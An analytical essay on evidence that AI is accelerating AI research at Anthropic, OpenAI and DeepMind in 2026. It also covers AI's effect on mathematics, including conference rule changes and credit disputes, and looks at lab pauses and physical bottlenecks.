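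A few weeks later DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told an interviewer that recursive self-improvement was a major factor in the lab's recent progress (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). This may not conflict with the October report, which could not have covered the models DeepMind released between then and the end of November. Kavukcuoglu was also using the term for AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, which can happen without any change in the overall pace. A chief executive has reasons to make the company's progress sound fast, and the staff who write a safety report may prefer a finding that requires no new precautions.

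In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI says it has met its goal of building an automated "research intern" by September 2026. The system can do well-defined research tasks under direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still choose the research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. OpenAI's figures mostly measure activity. It reports 3.1 days of agent work for each day a person works, or 24.8 hours per eight-hour day. One researcher can run several agents at once, as eWeek points out in *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*. Three agents working the full eight hours would nearly match OpenAI's figure even if the researcher threw away everything they produced.

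METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data, which is more access than outsiders usually get. The main public evidence of faster model improvement is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before. Other reasonable analyses give 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including models from all developers gives 1.4.

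METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the increase. AI alone would then have raised the pace from 1 to about 1.7 on the main estimate, and to about 1.3 on the estimate with all developers. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. Mowshowitz cites this forecast as an example of how far even close observers had underestimated the effect, and notes that METR's own team hadn't expected substantial acceleration either. But if the lower estimate is correct, Greenblatt's forecast was about right.

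AI may also have caused much less of the increase. After METR published its assessment, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist pointed out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the pace of OpenAI's progress had doubled in 2024, when the company began training models to reason at length before answering. Coding agents weren't yet good enough to explain that. Anthropic's progress sped up by a similar amount about a year later, possibly because it adopted the same kind of training then.

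*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR agrees causes other than AI probably contributed to the change in Anthropic's pace of progress in late 2025, and that METR is confident faster growth in training compute doesn't explain it. But Anthropic's redactions prevent outsiders from checking METR's reasoning. Anthropic's future pace should help settle the question. If the company has caught up on one technique, progress should continue at the new pace, but if AI is increasingly doing the research, the pace should keep rising.

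### Four explanations for the gap

AI's abilities have grown much faster than its measured effect on progress. One explanation is that something other than coding limits research. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) uses METR's estimate to calculate how much faster researchers would have to work to double the pace of progress. Models improve through larger training runs as well as better methods, and methods depend on experiments as well as labor. If labor and experiments matter equally, making labor nine times as fast makes methods improve only three times as fast (the square root of nine).

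If larger training runs and better methods had each supplied half of earlier progress, the overall pace would be:

pace = 0.5 + 0.5 × √(speed-up of labor)

| Speed-up of researchers' work | Overall pace of progress |
|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 1.05 times |
| 3 times | 1.4 times |
| 9 times | 2 times |

Cotra raises the last requirement to about 10 times, because ideas get harder to find. This is close to the estimate of 12 times by Anthropic's staff, though METR's trial is a reason to distrust such estimates. The first row may describe DeepMind. If AI made its researchers 20 percent more productive, progress would be only 5 percent faster, a change too small to detect in an index based on a handful of models.

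OpenAI's data provide some support for this explanation. In *Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong estimates from the charts in OpenAI's second report, *The jagged frontier* (November 2026), that researchers' use of AI agents had grown about tenfold since July and code per person had risen similarly, while experiments per researcher had almost leveled off. One would expect this if chips for experiments had become scarce, but experiments could also have leveled off because researchers ran out of time to think of good ones. Experiments per researcher had reached a record in August, but The Rundown AI notes that OpenAI also had more computing power by then, so it is hard to say how much of that rise came from AI.

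People's attention could be another limit. At OpenAI, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed a person to step in. A researcher who supervises five agents may spend the day answering their questions. However, METR observed no bottleneck at Anthropic that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted that analysis too.

The second explanation is that laboratories have not yet reorganized. Engineers who used to write code now ask AI for it, then pass it to the same reviewers and wait for the same meetings. If so, laboratories may be missing gains like those of the startups that studied how other companies had reorganized. Fourie found no change in research team size through 2025, which fits this explanation. However, many papers appear a year or more after the team forms, so much of the work studied would have begun before researchers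 had capable agents. A team could also reorganize completely without changing its size.

Harder problems could also have offset the gains from AI, as may have happened in chip design. DeepMind's steady index is equally consistent with AI having had no effect and with AI having prevented a slowdown. Telling these apart would require knowing how fast DeepMind would have progressed without AI.

Finally, the measurements may be wrong, and counts of code are especially unreliable. Kwa tried to infer how much faster Anthropic's researchers work from how much code they write, and a commenter gave an example of the problem. If researchers spend half their time coding and half on other work that every project needs, then even instant coding would let them finish only twice as many projects, and so write only twice as much useful code. If code per person rises eightfold, either AI is also speeding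 up the other work or much of the code is not useful.

In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2." A doubling of the pace is a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, recounts that the central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's own indicators. Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a true figure above two plausible. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR finds it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

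A company could separate these explanations with experiments on its own teams:

| Explanation | Result that would support it |
|---|---|
| Too little computing power | Teams speed up when they get more chips for experiments, but not when they get more AI agents |
| Too little review and direction | Finished work waits longer and longer for a person's decision, and teams speed up when experienced researchers join |
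| Reorganization not yet done | Teams that change how they work pull ahead of teams with the same models and chips |
| Harder problems | With AI, researchers can repeat an advance from 2023 in a fraction of the original time, but new advances come no sooner |
| Poor measurement | Different measures give very different speeds for the same company over the same months |

METR's estimates for Anthropic, which range from 1.1 to 2.9 times, already fit the last row, but that doesn't rule out the other rows. A laboratory could be both short of chips and badly organized, and its index could be too imprecise to show either.

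### Mathematics in 2026

AI has changed mathematics faster than it has changed AI research. In the LessWrong post *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in the six months to early December, compared with a previous record of four in a whole year.

Some of this came from organizing the work differently. A mathematician usually chooses a problem carefully, because an attempt can take months or years. According to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. In October it posted 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 of the problems, about 9 percent of the total. A person who spent three months on each problem and succeeded with one in eleven would wait almost three years between results on average. When an attempt takes little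 effort, it makes sense to try everything and keep what works. A forecaster's list of a mathematician's tasks would probably have included finding a proof, but not trying thousands of problems at once.

Checking then became scarce. The Xena Project, a group that works on computer-checked mathematics, found that about 45 percent of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check, which leaves about 400 without it. If each of those took two weeks to referee, one person would need more than 15 years to get through them. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the day after posting them because of a sign error.

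Proof code settles whether a result is right but does little to help readers understand it. In September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in mathematics, argued in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026) that understanding is the real goal and that solving famous problems is only a proxy for it. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems. Solving a problem used to be good evidence that the solver understood it, and mathematicians relied on this when deciding whom to publish and hire.

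STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has changed its rules for 2027 because, its organizers say, AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Nobody may submit more than five papers. Submissions are public and carry the authors' names, and each needs a video in which an author explains the work. Both authors and reviewers may use AI. By November the conference had 1,665 submissions, more than twice the 800 or so that the two previous editions drew. The new rules create work that no earlier list of a computer scientist's tasks would have included, such as recording a video to show that an author understands the paper.

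Mathematicians also disagree about who should get credit. *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) reports that thousands of them have signed a declaration that reserves credit for people. OpenAI signs papers as a company, while Anthropic lists its model Claude as the author. OpenAI proved that quantum Yang–Mills theory, part of the physics of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined. A committee of outside experts accepted the proof but objected that it had not properly credited the earlier human work it relied on. A group of theory faculty now urges hiring committees to look at no more than three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onward, and to test how well the candidate understands them.

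Mathematics is a favorable case for AI because proofs have clear standards of correctness and a mathematician doesn't need thousands of chips to test an idea. AI has had a very visible effect on mathematics, while its effect on AI research is disputed. This is some evidence that the need for experiments and judgment holds back AI research more than a shortage of labor does. It isn't conclusive, because companies have also trained their models heavily on mathematics. The new rules at STOC also suggest that people can reorganize within months when a change overwhelms the old arrangements, although so far they have changed how they judge research more than how they do it.

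### Whether the old delays will shrink

AI laboratories will probably reorganize faster than factories and shipping lines, which took decades. A researcher can start using a new model the day it comes out, and the tenfold growth in AI use at OpenAI took only about four months. A laboratory also controls most of its own process, unlike the shipping lines that adopted containers.

AI can also do much of the work of reorganizing, unlike a motor, which could not redesign the factory around it. An AI agent could draft new directories and accounting methods like those AT&T needed for dial service. If old software slows a laboratory down, AI may be able to replace it, as it did in Sumner's rewrite of Bun.

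Other delays are physical. Laboratories need data centers to run more AI and test more ideas. The International Energy Agency reported in November 2026 that slow connections to the electricity grid and shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment were limiting the growth of data centers. A company might also use AI to prepare a large training run in two days instead of two weeks and still have to wait months for the result.

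Still, Google released four Gemini 4 models in seven weeks, so a company doesn't always need long gaps between releases. But these models may have shared much of their training, in which case we can't infer much from their release dates about how long it takes to develop a model from scratch.

People also slow AI development on purpose. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned of the risks and hoped for a slowdown. On November 30 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and that it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. METR's assessment of Anthropic took eleven weeks. At twice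 the old pace, a company makes as much progress during a review of that length as it used to make in five months.

These pauses may have little effect on the overall timing. The AI Futures Project estimated that Anthropic's six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. A company can also reverse its decision to pause, especially if its competitors don't wait. It could drop a 14-day waiting period in an afternoon, whereas a shortage of grid connections lasts until somebody builds them.
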